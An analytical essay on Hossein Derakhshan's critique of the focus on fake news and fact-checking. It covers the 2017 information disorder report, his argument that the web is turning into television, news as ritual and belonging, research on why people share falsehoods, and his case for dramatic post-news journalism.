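# Hossein Derakhshan's later critique of the focus on fake news and fact-checking

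## What the 2017 report said about information disorder

Hossein Derakhshan is an Iranian-Canadian writer and media researcher who wrote *Information Disorder* (2017), a report for the Council of Europe, with Claire Wardle. They urged people to stop using the phrase "fake news" and proposed a set of terms to replace it. In his own essays, some of which predate the report, Derakhshan argues more broadly that false stories are a symptom of the decline of text, of people consuming news for emotion and belonging, and of lost trust. If he is right, fact-checking cannot address these causes. Some of this argument already appears in the 2017 report.

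Derakhshan started a Persian blog in September 2001, while living in Toronto, and his step-by-step guide for other Persian writers who wanted to start one earned him the nickname "blogfather". The Iranian authorities arrested him in Tehran in November 2008 over his writing and online activism, and a court later sentenced him to nineteen and a half years in prison. He served six before the Supreme Leader pardoned him in November 2014. After his release he found blogs in decline and wrote an essay about it, "The Web We Have to Save" (2015). In 2018 he was a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, and at the MIT Media Lab. *Biography*, a page on his website, dates the writing of the report to that year, but the report was out by October 2017. After the fellowships he took a master's degree at the London School of Economics (LSE) and began a doctorate there.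 According to his LSE profile, *Hossein Derakhshan*, the doctorate is about the everyday experience of mass personalisation, the automated tailoring of content to each individual across a whole population. An undated author profile, also titled *Hossein Derakhshan*, places him more recently at King's College London, working on much the same theme.

### Why not "fake news"

The Council of Europe commissioned the report because its member states were increasingly worried about campaigns designed to sow mistrust and sharpen national, ethnic, racial and religious divisions, according to its press release of 31 October 2017, *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment*. Wardle ran First Draft, an organisation working on trust and truth online.

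Wardle and Derakhshan wrote the report a year after Donald Trump's election, when invented news stories had become a popular explanation for the result. The figures behind that explanation came from Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News, who found that the 20 most successful false election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in the last three months of the campaign, against 7.4 million for the 20 most successful stories from major news sites. Wardle and Derakhshan repeat these figures but do not conclude that the stories swung the vote. They write of disinformation campaigns in general that "empirical data about the exact influence of such campaigns does not exist."

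Wardle and Derakhshan reject the term "fake news" for two reasons. First, they consider it "woefully inadequate" for what it is supposed to describe. They cite a review of 34 academic articles published between 2003 and 2017, in which the phrase referred to satire, parody, fabrication, manipulation, advertising and propaganda. Second, politicians around the world had begun to call news organisations "fake news" when they disliked the coverage, and the phrase was becoming a way for the powerful to restrict and undermine a free press. Both problems affect regulation. Wardle and Derakhshan ask whether a minister who proposes to act against fake news is targeting a website that invents stories for profit or a loose network of bored American teenagers. They want no legislation until people agree on what the terms mean.

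### Three types of disorder

Wardle and Derakhshan use "information disorder" as their umbrella term, and they classify what falls under it by whether the content is false and whether anyone means harm by it. Misinformation is false, but the people behind it mean no harm. Disinformation is false, and someone creates or shares it to harm a person, social group, organisation or country. Malinformation is genuine, and someone uses it to do harm, often by making private material public. They include some hate speech and harassment in malinformation because an attacker may target people for something true about them, such as their religion.

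*Information Disorder* takes examples of disinformation, misinformation and malinformation from the French presidential election of 2017. The disinformation included a sophisticated duplicate of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*, with a false article claiming that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron. It also included documents falsely showing that he had an offshore account in the Bahamas, and rumours about him that loose networks of Twitter users spread by posting identical messages at the same moment. The misinformation came after the attack on the Champs-Élysées on 20 April, when people on social media shared the false news that a second policeman had died. Most of them were trying to help and had not looked closely at what they were sharing. The malinformation was the leak of Macron's emails on the Friday before the run-off of 7 May, minutes before the French media blackout began.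 The emails were all or mostly real, but Macron's campaign had allegedly planted false material among them to blunt the effect of a leak, so the example may not be purely malinformation.

The report defines misinformation and disinformation inconsistently. Its summary distinguishes them by the intent of whoever shares a falsehood, but its main text distinguishes them by the intent of whoever created it. A forged article that a well-meaning reader passes on to her family is therefore misinformation by the summary's definition and disinformation by the main text's. The definitions also fit poorly with falsehoods told for money. Young people in Veles, a small Macedonian city, ran sites full of sensational stories for American readers. By one account that Wardle and Derakhshan quote, these young people wanted pocket money and did not care who won the 2016 presidential election. On a strict reading,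 stories told without any wish to harm are not disinformation, yet Wardle and Derakhshan discuss the Veles sites as disinformation with a financial motive.

### Agents, messages, interpreters

Because the type of a falsehood does not explain how it spread, Wardle and Derakhshan also divide each case into three elements: the agent who makes or spreads the content, the message, and the interpreter who receives it. They ask whether the agent is an official body, such as an intelligence service, or a few citizens, whether it uses automated accounts, and whether its motive is money, politics, the wish to connect with a group, or a psychological reward such as prestige. They ask whether the message is meant to last through a war or only through an afternoon of breaking news, whether it is legal, and whether it poses as an official source. They also ask about its target, which often differs from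 its audience, as when someone sends voters a smear to damage a candidate. For the interpreter, they draw on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who held that people can accept a message as its maker meant it, accept it in part, or reject it.

A message goes through three phases. Someone creates it, someone turns it into a media product, and someone distributes it. *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*, the First Draft article that launched the report, calls the second phase "(re)production", which is a better name because other people can remake a message and redistribute it endlessly. Different agents may handle each phase. The planner of a state campaign has different motives from the low-paid trolls who write its posts, and a cable news editor who picks up one of those posts may know nothing about the planner or the trolls. An interpreter who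 shares the message becomes the next agent, and the cycle starts again.

The scheme has a practical use, since cutting off advertising income might close a hoax site run for profit but would hardly affect an intelligence service. It also includes respectable news organisations among the possible spreaders of false information. Wardle and Derakhshan argue that manipulators' main aim is to get these organisations to repeat a rumour: "Without amplification, dis-information goes nowhere."

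### Emotion, images and trust

Wardle and Derakhshan argue that a message is more appealing and more likely to spread when it provokes an emotional response, has a powerful visual component, tells a strong story and is seen repeatedly. In their account, the most successful content plays on feelings of superiority, anger or fear, because these drive sharing among people who want to connect with their "tribes". Friends can see likes and shares, so users tend to post what their friends would expect of them, sometimes without much trusting it themselves. Wardle and Derakhshan draw on the communication scholar James Carey, who saw news as partly a ritual that confirms a shared view of the world. They call this a key argument of the report and conclude that if human brains do not always work rationally, then "simply disseminating more quality information is not the answer."

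Wardle and Derakhshan thought the phrase "fake news" had also done damage by leading everyone to look for invented articles. When First Draft, Wardle's own organisation, monitored elections in France and the UK, it found almost no fabricated news sites of the American kind. It did find large numbers of misleading images, infographics and memes, which were the most shared and the hardest to debunk, though the report gives no counts. They argue that people process images much faster than text and so are less likely to think critically about them. Tools for checking visual material also lagged behind those for checking text. In 2017 the public had no reverse search engine for video.

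The report gives less space to trust. Wardle and Derakhshan open with a list of eight fronts on which work is needed. The list includes television, mainly for amplifying poor information that began online, and "declining trust in evidence", which they explain in one sentence as the failure of different communities to share "a sense of reality based on facts and expertise." In a short later passage on trust in the media, they quote the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, who thought that the problem was trust and not fake news, and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who pointed out that trust in institutions had been falling for decades, so digital technology was probably not the main cause of the political shocks of 2016. They agree that trust will be slow to repair but do not pursue the subject further.

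The report's introduction does mention deeper causes, such as the collapse of the welfare state and the failure of democratic institutions to provide public services, and calls neglecting the structural reasons why false information works "a grave mistake". First Draft put it more strongly in its launch article, published the same day as the report. It already described the problems of information disorder as "the symptoms of a host of global socio-economic shifts" and argued that solutions have to address those causes as well as algorithms and regulation.

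### The recommendations

Few of the recommendations go that deep. The summary mentions thirty-four of them, but the report lists thirty-five, the number the Council of Europe also gave.

Thirteen of the report's recommendations are for technology companies. Wardle and Derakhshan want the platforms to set up an independent international advisory council, give researchers data on whether their countermeasures work, publish their criteria for moving content down the feed, cut off the income of people who spread disinformation, and act faster against automated accounts. They also ask for proper moderation in languages other than English and for attention to audio and images as well as text. To weaken filter bubbles, the narrow selections of agreeable content that algorithms produce, they suggest letting users adjust the algorithms for their feeds and search results, and read without showing others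 what they read. They also suggest replacing "follow" and "like", which imply agreement with a publication, with a neutral word such as "subscribe", because this might make people more willing to look at views they dislike.

The 2017 report recommends that governments commission research to map the problem in each country, keep advertising off fabricated news sites, and require disclosure of who buys political advertisements on Facebook and whom they target. Governments should also support public service media and local newspapers, whose decline leaves a gap that worse sources can fill, and require platforms to carry a minimum of public service news. News organisations should not use sensational headlines on Facebook that they would not run on their own sites, or seek "scoops" in debunking, since it makes little sense for several newsrooms to check the same claim. Funders should pay for testing,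 through fewer and larger grants, because the rush for solutions makes it tempting to back whatever *seems* appropriate. The report also has shorter lists of recommendations for civil society and for education ministries, whose main task would be to develop a common curriculum in news literacy.

### For and against fact-checking

Wardle and Derakhshan call the growth of fact-checking "a very positive development", and they ask platforms to build tools that help the public check rumours for themselves. They also report evidence in its favour. A 2010 paper had proposed a "backfire effect", in which corrections harden the false belief, but later researchers could not reproduce it and found that corrections nudge people, including Trump's supporters, towards the truth. In a 2015 experiment, misperceptions fell significantly when Facebook showed related stories directly under a false post. Other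 researchers had found that warning labels and pop-up boxes slow down sharing. Facebook had been marking articles that outside fact-checkers disputed since December 2016, but it was impossible to know whether these labels also slowed sharing because the company refused to release the results, even to the fact-checkers.

Wardle and Derakhshan doubt the effectiveness of fact-checking for several reasons. Corrections changed what Trump's supporters believed about a claim but hardly changed how they felt about him. Wardle and Derakhshan conclude that facts "just don't matter for our decision-making." This goes well beyond a finding about feelings towards one politician, although they add that psychologists have a good deal of other support for it. They also doubt that corrections reach the people who spread a rumour. Saper Vedere, a Belgian start-up, mapped the Twitter accounts that discussed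 the rumour about Macron and Saudi money and those that discussed its debunking, and the two groups barely overlapped. However, the map covers only people who posted, so it cannot show who read the correction without posting about it. They also cite the journalist Brooke Borel, who doubted that fact-checking alone could help readers who already distrust the fact-checkers.

Debunking a rumour can also spread it. Members of the message board 4chan celebrated articles that debunked the Macron leaks, because any coverage counted as engagement. First Draft had therefore used software that predicts how far a post will spread over the next twenty-four hours, and did not debunk rumours that were unlikely to spread. Wardle and Derakhshan call this "strategic silence" and want newsrooms to agree on rules for it. They also want "source-checking" alongside fact-checking, which means checking who published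 a story before examining its content, for example whether a supposed news site was registered in Macedonia two weeks earlier.

In its most critical sentence, the report concludes that pushing out more factual information is "potentially a waste of time and resources" if those who do it do not sufficiently understand the emotional and ritual side of communication. It proposes a better form of correction. Research suggested that people give up a false belief more easily when something else replaces it, so a fact-checker would do better to tell a story about Barack Obama going to his local church with his family than to state that he is not a Muslim.

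Wardle repeated the warning more strongly in the press release, referring to a possible "complete waste of time". In the same release, Derakhshan first called fact-checking and debunking "indispensable". He then said that rumours and conspiracy theories also had to be fought with powerful narratives that borrow the techniques of disinformation: emotion, repetition and strong images.

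## The decline of text and the return of television

Derakhshan called fact-checking indispensable in October 2017, but for more than two years he had been making an argument that implies it is of little use. He held that the web was a medium of text and links, and that social media platforms replaced it with a feed that works like television, which favours emotion over reasoning. According to this argument, people who follow politics through such a feed think less clearly about it even when everything they watch is true, so correcting false stories does not repair the main damage. He published the first part of the argument in 2015 and most of the rest in 2016, before the Council of Europe report, and repeated it in the weeks before and after the report's release.

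### From links to the stream

"The Web We Have to Save" came out in July 2015, eight months after Derakhshan left prison. It describes a move from a "books-internet" to a "television-internet", as Global Voices' *After 6 Years in Jail* (2015) reported. In his account, the new internet was "linear, passive, programmed and inward-looking", and logging on to Facebook was like switching on a personal television.

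In Derakhshan's account, the hyperlink had gone missing. In the abstract of his 2016 re:publica talk, *The post-Web Internet*, he calls the link "a relation rather than an object", because it connects distant pieces of text and no central editor decides the order in which people read them. Bloggers also used links to argue with each other. In an undated interview with Maiello, *Why the Web Is Dying*, Derakhshan explained that comments were a conversation between readers and authors, while links were a conversation between authors, in which one blogger would quote another's post, link to it and discuss it.

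Social media platforms have a commercial reason to discourage links, because they earn money by showing advertisements to people who stay, and a link sends people elsewhere. They therefore offer what Derakhshan calls the stream, an endless sequence of posts selected and ordered by the platform's algorithms. He did not think hashtags made up for the loss of links. They group posts under a label without connecting one particular text to another, and he told Nieman Storyboard's *5(ish) Questions* (2017) that they "comfort rather than challenge or surprise".

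He thought the stream was worse than television in one respect. In *Social Media Is Killing Discourse Because It's Too Much Like TV*, published in MIT Technology Review three weeks after Trump's election in 2016, he pointed out that human editors still choose the television news, so viewers sometimes see things that challenge their opinions. Platforms choose what will keep each user comfortable, because nobody wants to spend time where everyone seems to disapprove of them.

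Derakhshan complains both that pictures have displaced text and that a few companies select what people see to hold their attention. He does not separate these complaints, though either problem can occur without the other. A company could still fill an all-text feed with posts that flatter its readers, and a website full of links could consist mostly of video. He also has a personal stake in the argument, because his blog once drew 20,000 visitors a day and he lost his medium to the change he describes. But his six years offline let him compare the internet before and after that change, which most people had experienced only gradually.

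### What Derakhshan takes from Neil Postman

Derakhshan bases his claim that television harms reasoning on *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) by Neil Postman, a media scholar at New York University. Postman thought that every technology has a built-in bias towards certain uses, and that television's is towards entertainment. He credited print with encouraging "mature discourse", including the ability to think conceptually and deductively (quoted by the American free-speech organisation FIRE). He objected to television presenting every subject as entertainment, including the news, though he didn't object to entertaining programmes themselves. He also argued that television leaves viewers with emotions that pollsters mistake for opinions.

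This led Postman to an unusual definition of disinformation, which Derakhshan quotes in both of his main essays of 2016. Postman defined it as "misplaced, irrelevant, fragmented or superficial information", not necessarily false, that makes people feel they know something while leading them away from knowing it. His example was American television coverage of the hostage crisis in Tehran, which began in 1979. Every one of those broadcasts could have passed a fact-check. Few stories had received such continuous attention, and everyone had an opinion about it, yet Postman doubted that one American in a hundred knew what language Iranians speak.

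The 2017 report uses "disinformation" only for falsehoods meant to harm. What Postman describes can fall outside all three of the report's categories, because it may be entirely true and involve no intent to harm. Derakhshan had quoted Postman's idea of disinformation approvingly a year before the report. The terms were easy to confuse even then. When the magazine Kosovo 2.0 reprinted one of the essays in December 2016, its version had Postman defining "misinformation" instead of "disinformation".

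If Postman is right, fact-checking addresses the wrong problem. It can correct ignorance, but Postman asked what to do "if we take ignorance to be knowledge". Derakhshan opens the *MIT Technology Review* essay by arguing that even if Facebook repaired the algorithms that promote phony stories, social media would still amount to television's victory over every other medium.

On the day that essay appeared, the journalist Mathew Ingram applied it to fact-checking in *Here’s One Reason Why Facebook and Twitter Aren’t Good for News* (Ingram, 2016). He wrote that the more the media checked Trump's claims, the more Trump's supporters dismissed the outlets as biased. He gives no evidence for this, and research that Wardle and Derakhshan later cited suggests that fact-checks did change what those supporters believed. Their feelings about Trump barely changed, however, which is closer to what Postman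 would have expected.

Postman's definition is also very broad. Most short news items, in newspapers as well as on television, are fragmented or superficial to some degree, and Derakhshan offers no way to tell which ones lead people away from knowledge.

### The £350 million claim

Derakhshan's best illustration comes from Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used it in "Text vs. World Trumps", an essay on his blog that IBTimes UK also published in 2016 as *The emerging illiterate class is hooked on Facebook videos*. The Leave campaign claimed that Britain sent £350 million a week to the EU and suggested spending it on the National Health Service. The figure was misleading, partly because it ignored Britain's rebate.

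Anyone who wanted a debunking could find one on the web or in print. On television, Derakhshan writes, "talking about numbers and maths is always boring and useless". Broadcasters followed the impartiality rules and gave both sides equal time, which he thought did not do justice to such a complex subject. After the vote, people who had made the pledge denied it. He quotes a Persian saying in which a stupid person throws a stone down a well and a hundred wise people cannot get it out.

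The example shows that a false claim can prevail even when a correction is available, but it does not show that television was the reason. The claim was itself a number, and the campaign spread it as text, in large letters on the side of a bus. Derakhshan does not compare voters who followed the campaign in print with those who watched it on television. He also quotes Justin Webb, a former North America editor at the BBC, who thought that audiences were "hungry for real knowledge" and wanted to get beyond claim and counter-claim. Webb blamed the way broadcasters applied impartiality. If Webb was right, broadcasters could have served those audiences better on television.

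### A post-Enlightenment era

In the same essay, Derakhshan described a "strange unease" among young people about reading anything over 140 characters, then the limit for a tweet. He predicted that written communication would become the privilege of a small elite, as in the Middle Ages, and that everyone else would become "21st century illiterates" who communicate mainly through images, videos and emojis. In April 2017 he put it a little more mildly, telling Nieman Storyboard that most people were losing access to complex texts. They "can still read," he said, "but when you can watch, why read?"

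In that interview he also gave reasons unrelated to platforms: welfare states were collapsing, overworked people wanted entertainment in their free time, and public schools were failing to teach critical thinking. The Council of Europe report also mentions the collapse of the welfare state.

"How Social Media Endangers Knowledge" appeared in *Wired* on 19 October 2017, twelve days before the report. It begins with Wikipedia, which had more money than ever but whose number of contributors was growing less than before. Derakhshan took this as a sign that "the very idea of knowledge itself is in danger", according to a digest of the article, *Wikipedia's Fate Shows How Social Media Endangers Knowledge*. One website's contributor numbers are weak evidence for so broad a claim, and they do not measure its readership. Jarche (2017), in *the medium is the message*, quotes a passage closer to the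 main argument, in which Derakhshan writes that social networks have "colonized the web for television's values" and that like buttons reward emotional appeals over rational ones. Derakhshan contrasts Google, which began as a PhD thesis, with Facebook, which began as a tool for judging classmates' looks.

In *Television has won*, published by Nieman Lab on 20 December 2017, seven weeks after the report, Derakhshan called this condition a "post-Enlightenment era", in which "text and reason are substituted by images and emotions". He considered television, old or new, to be its medium. His evidence is mostly commercial. He wrote that advertising for text was plummeting while investment in video grew, and that publishers had come to need Facebook and YouTube in the way that television producers need broadcasters and cable companies. Posts, like prime-time shows, had to go out at certain hours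 to find an audience. This evidence suggests that the web was adopting television's business practices, but it shows little about how well people were reasoning.

Derakhshan used the term "post-Enlightenment" again in the titles of a later Medium essay, "Television's Reinvention and the Era of Post-Enlightenment", and a 2021 book chapter, *Post-news Journalism in the Post-Enlightenment Era*. By then he saw journalism's future in long, emotional narratives.

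### Watching, reading and literacy

"Television has won" predicted that in 2018 the internet would "officially be something you watch". For news, that has largely come true, but later. Nielsen (2026), a co-author of the annual survey of news habits by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, points out in *2026 Digital News Report out* that 2026 was the first year in which a majority of people watched online news video in all 48 markets surveyed. In 45 of them, more people watched online news video than broadcast television news. About 77% of respondents watch it every week, according to The News Minute's *India gets 58% news from YouTube, 56% on WhatsApp*. The Reuters Institute also finds that people online increasingly prefer watching the news to reading it. Among those aged 18 to 24, 56% have never regularly read a newspaper.

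These figures count people, not hours of viewing. Meier (2026) notes in *More Viewers Watch Online Video News Than Broadcast TV News* that television news may still be ahead in minutes viewed. The 77% also includes anyone who watches one clip a week, even if they read a newspaper every morning. The survey therefore supports Derakhshan's view that watching has spread, but weekly audience figures for video cannot show how far it has replaced reading.

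His evidence in 2016 was weaker. He cited a Facebook vice-president who expected video to take over the news feed. Social media companies were then urging newsrooms to invest in video, and much of that push rested on faulty and misleading metrics, according to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). He also cited Oxford research in which online video was growing in most of the world but not in northern Europe, and guessed that a better work-life balance and better schools kept people reading there. That exception has not lasted. In the 2026 survey, majorities watch online news video even in Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, the only countries where television news still equals or leads online video.

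The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills gives some support to his concern about literacy. It tested adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, and found that literacy had clearly improved over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark. Elsewhere it had stagnated or fallen. On average, about a quarter of adults in OECD countries could understand short, simple texts at best. This is a serious problem, but the other three-quarters or so are a far larger group than a medieval elite of politicians and monks. The survey also doesn't establish that video is to blame.

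### Objections

The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, replied to the *MIT Technology Review* essay that much of the harm in the 2016 election came from text, and added that Trump rarely used images in his tweets. It also said, without giving figures, that Instagram, a platform for pictures, had the least abuse and misinformation of the major networks. It blamed platforms whose design promotes novelty, instant response and the quick spread of lies. American Affairs' *Anti-Social Media* (2023) likewise attributes the decline of civic skills partly to how people respond to each other on text-rich platforms such as Twitter and Facebook.

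Derakhshan is inconsistent about Twitter. In November 2016 he wrote that Facebook and Twitter had made the internet image-centred. Five months later he described Twitter as the most text- and link-friendly platform apart from Medium. If the second description is right, Trump did very well on one of the networks that Derakhshan should have worried about least. This objection weakens his complaint about images much more than his complaint about algorithms that select for comfort.

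Derakhshan concedes less on whether video can inform. When Maiello asked him if people could make critical use of images on the web, he answered "Don't think so" and called the return to images "a regression in history". This seems too strong. According to The Common Reader, Charles McGrath, who edited the *New York Times Book Review*, was already recommending television for enlightenment in 1995, though he meant drama, not news. The Reuters Institute considers some creators and other newcomers to news credible and innovative, and Nielsen reports that people who get news from creators use more traditional media than the average respondent. Derakhshan himself wanted strong images in the fight against rumours when the Council of Europe launched the report.

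Other writers accept much of Postman but doubt that the internet is just television again. Hannan (2023) argues in *Trolling Ourselves to Death* that people are now trolling themselves to death more than amusing themselves. An essay in Eurozine attributes Trump's success to features of the internet that television lacks: it involves people immediately with countless others, blurs their sense of the unsayable by taking speech out of its social context, and makes them shameless by detaching them from their real-life community. Derakhshan's own later research suggests more continuity with television. For his master's dissertation, *Post-Television Prime Time*, he interviewed people about their everyday use of mobile devices and found that its habits and meanings still resembled those of the television era, with several prime times spread over the day instead of one. But a small set of interviews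 about routines cannot settle whether people argue differently on a phone than in front of a television.

The hardest part of Derakhshan's argument to establish is that a change of medium changes politics. He concedes that without growing inequality, a shrinking middle class and threatened jobs, "there would be no Trump or Berlusconi or Brexit", and that media can only "twist, divert, or disrupt" what other forces create. Silvio Berlusconi, a television magnate, first became Italy's prime minister in 1994, a decade before Facebook existed, so his rise may be evidence against television but not against the stream. Testing even the modest version of the claim would mean giving people the same news as text and as video, then comparing what they learned and how they judged it. Derakhshan cites no such experiment in the 2016 essays or in "Television has won".

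## News as belonging and drama, and the question of trust

In his essays on television, Derakhshan blames the medium for people's poor grasp of politics. His other explanation, which would hold in any medium, is that people follow the news partly to belong to a group and to enjoy a drama. He takes this idea from James Carey, whom the 2017 report also relies on.

Carey contrasted two ways of thinking about communication. On the transmission view, one party sends information to another. A newspaper is a tool for spreading knowledge, and researchers ask whether it enlightens or misleads its readers. On the ritual view, communication represents beliefs that people already share. Carey compared reading a newspaper to attending a church service, where people learn nothing new but see a particular view of the world confirmed. He also thought that readers experience news as a drama. Derakhshan (2018)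 wrote in an essay on Medium that when people read about a corrupt politician, "we take sides, and we want our side to win."

Suppose a man shares an invented story about a candidate he hates. On the transmission view, he has been misinformed and a correction should help, but on the ritual view he has shown his friends whose side he is on, which a correction doesn't change. Carey thought the two views were compatible, and the man may also believe the story.

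### Sharing as a performance

In November 2017 Wardle and Derakhshan made this argument to a wider public in a Guardian article, "How did the news go 'fake'? When the media went social". They named the same four motives for creating false content as in their report (political, financial, psychological and social) and wanted people to take the social motive more seriously. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday life to theatre, in which people try to manage the impression they make on an audience.

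According to the report, this matters more now because social media has made people's news choices public again. People once got their news together, from town criers or around the family television, before portable radios and then smartphones made it a solitary activity. Wardle and Derakhshan add the sociologist Michel Maffesoli's idea that a person belongs to many small, temporary groups in the course of a day, and so has to decide what to share with each.

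In the Guardian article, Wardle and Derakhshan object that Facebook, by flagging disputed posts, assumes readers are rational and will drop a story once they learn it is doubtful. This objection doesn't quite follow from Goffman, because performers care what their audience thinks. A visible warning could make a post embarrassing to share, even for someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They consider this possibility in the report, where they ask how to make sharing false information "publicly shameful and embarrassing".

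Derakhshan later dropped one part of the report's account of belonging. In 2017, he and Wardle wrote that "the fundamental problem" was that filter bubbles leave people with only opinions that validate their own. In *Mass personalization of truth*, his Nieman Lab prediction for 2021, he called the filter bubble "a now discredited theory". He wrote that people do come across different ideas, and that their beliefs have little to do with how much dissent they see, though he named no studies in the piece. His later position fits the ritual view better than the report did, since churchgoers can keep their faith while knowing that others believe differently.

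He had also become wary of claims about the power of media. In re:publica's 2019 interview *#rp19 speaker Hossein Derakhshan*, he complained that politicians and the public think media affect society "the way viruses infect bodies", an error he said "only incites censorship". This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 and 2017 essays, where he described social media as a danger to knowledge, or with the report's main metaphor, "information pollution".

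### Why people share falsehoods

Much of the 2017 report's evidence for the role of belonging concerns how people interpret information. In a 1950s study, students from two Ivy League colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams, and each group was more likely to think the referees were right when a call favoured its own side. Dan Kahan of Yale and his colleagues similarly found that participants twisted data on gun control and climate change to support their own politics. Neither study shows why people pass on false stories.

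In a later study, *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (2021), Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and matched their answers to the stories they had shared. Those who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news, and they picked stories that made those opponents look bad. They shared partisan stories from credible outlets for the same reason. These results contradicted the idea that people share false stories out of ignorance.

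This is good evidence for Derakhshan's view that people take sides in the news as they would in a drama, though matching survey answers to behaviour cannot prove that hatred causes the sharing. It also suggests that attacking the other side matters at least as much as feeling close to one's own. The political scientist Péter Krekó argues similarly in Eurozine that tribal politics needs myths about the enemy and that disinformation provides the raw material for them. The magazine's editors call disinformation a symptom of illiberalism or, "better, its medium". That view is close to Derakhshan's, but it attributes the problem to party politics rather than the decline of text.

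In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a larger role for inattention. They showed about a thousand Americans 36 true and false political headlines, asking some whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. People rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 6 points more willing to consider sharing them. They were 19 points more willing to consider sharing headlines that suited their party than those that didn't. On their own, these results fit the idea of sharing as a performance.

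But most participants also said that it was important to share only accurate news. To get people thinking about accuracy, the researchers messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing American sites, and asked them to judge the accuracy of a single non-political headline. The quality of the news sources these users shared afterwards rose slightly, which suggests that sharing isn't purely a matter of belonging. In another experiment, the researchers attributed about half of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, a third to confusion about what was true, and only 16% to people who knew the headlines were false.

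Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2023) argue for a third cause in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*. In their experiments, with 2,476 participants, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. These people also shared stories that went against their own politics. Neither partisan hatred nor a wish to please their political group explains this well. Yet the researchers think the habit forms because platforms reward posts that attract attention. Someone may therefore start by performing for friends and, after enough likes, keep sharing without thinking about those friends.

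Derakhshan has good grounds for saying that people often share stories for reasons other than belief. But he and Wardle go too far when they treat readers as if facts could rarely persuade them. Many people care about accuracy but aren't thinking about it as they scroll, a more hopeful finding for anyone who wants to correct falsehoods.

### The argument that news is dying

By 2018 Derakhshan had turned from false stories to the state of news in general. That March, at Harvard, he watched two reporters from NPR and ProPublica receive a prize for "Lost Mothers", their investigation into American women who die in childbirth. He wondered why the news industry kept shrinking if it could produce work this good.

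His answer in the Medium essay depends on distinguishing journalism from news. He defines journalism as any sincere public account of contemporary affairs, and news as one standardised form of it. In his account, news took shape about two hundred years ago and grew quickly with the electric telegraph in the 1830s. Short bulletins from far away gave a growing middle class a sense of its place in a wider world. News also gave people something to talk about. Derakhshan cites the sociologist Michael Schudson, who noted that journalists have always hoped to astonish people at breakfast more than to help them understand things.

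Derakhshan argues that news has lost both of these functions. People can experience the wider world through cheap flights and the internet, and many have lost interest in it anyway. They have Netflix for drama. What remains, he says, has split into short notifications, often straight from a politician or a police department, which few people will pay for, and long investigations, documentaries and podcasts, which have a steady or growing market. The 800-word news report in between, which dozens of other sites also carry, makes less and less sense. He repeated the argument in Nieman Lab's *The news is dying but journalism will not and should not* (2018), in the Guardian in February 2019, at the re:publica conference that spring and in his 2021 book chapter.

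Derakhshan cites Pew Research Center figures showing that weekday circulation of American daily newspapers fell to 35 million in 2016, the lowest since 1945, and that the number of professional journalists fell by about 40% in a decade. These figures show that the industry declined, but not that readers lost interest. He acknowledges that Google and Facebook took control of distribution and advertising money. Newspapers would have shrunk after that even if their readers had been as curious as ever.

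His evidence that people have turned away from the world has a similar weakness. The three big American television networks broadcast 4,828 minutes of international news in 1989 and 2,127 in 2000. But the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, so starting there exaggerates the decline, and the networks may have cut coverage because foreign bureaus are expensive. If people were turning from the global to the local, local newspapers should have done well, but Derakhshan admits that they were close to extinction. He replies that people's local news is now about their friends and family, with celebrities as "the cousins we don't see anymore". This idea is appealing and connects news to belonging, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost anything people look at can count as local news.

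The *New York Times* has gained millions of subscribers since Derakhshan suggested that its growth might be temporary. It had nearly doubled its subscribers to 3.5 million, which he thought might be a "Trump bump" among people who subscribed to show their resistance. By late 2025 it had more than 12 million. Many of them pay for games and recipes as well as reporting, so the figure doesn't show that the daily news report has recovered.

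Robin Kwong, who appeared on a panel with Derakhshan at the 2019 journalism festival in Perugia, offers a simpler explanation, which is that news was valuable when information was scarce. In *What art and drama can do for journalism*, he agrees that journalists should learn from the arts, but he doesn't base this on a theory about the end of globalisation.

### From more text to more drama

Derakhshan calls his alternative post-news journalism. He wants journalists to reinvent their work around drama, with experiments inspired by literature, theatre, cinema, photography and even music and dance. In *Post-news journalism*, a talk he gave in November 2019, he said that innovation should be about "radically new cultural forms" as well as technology and business models.

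This proposal is surprising because in 2016 Derakhshan had blamed emotion for displacing reason and called the return to images a regression. But he had already asked for emotional narratives against rumours when the Council of Europe launched the report, and he holds both positions in the Medium essay. He laments there that "faith is replacing facts" and that television reduces everything to entertainment, then places his hopes in podcasts and digital video.

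Podcasts consist mostly of words, so they can carry an argument, and a voice can also convey feeling. Derakhshan placed them halfway between Postman's worlds of print and television. Video is harder to reconcile with Derakhshan's earlier view of images. He now thought it could support "passionate public conversations about important policy issues" and reach far more people than academic books do.

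The two positions are compatible if the real problem is fragmentation. A six-hour documentary series can give background, follow a chain of causes and return to a doubtful point, which a feed of short clips cannot do. Derakhshan names the film-maker Errol Morris as a model. Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* (1988), about a man convicted of murdering a Dallas policeman, uses re-enactments and a haunting score to give the facts emotional force, and its evidence helped to free him.

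Derakhshan says that journalism must resist "the seduction of propaganda and entertainment", but he doesn't explain how to tell the journalism he proposes from either. Both use drama too, and a true story with a hero and a villain encourages the audience to take sides. On his account of news, taking sides is also part of what makes false stories attractive. His definition of news also changed. In 2018 he described it as a drama by nature, with a calm beginning, a disruption and the prospect of a resolution. A year later he defined it as "short-form rational factual narratives", in contrast to long, emotional ones. If news was always drama, he is mostly proposing longer journalism rather than a new kind.

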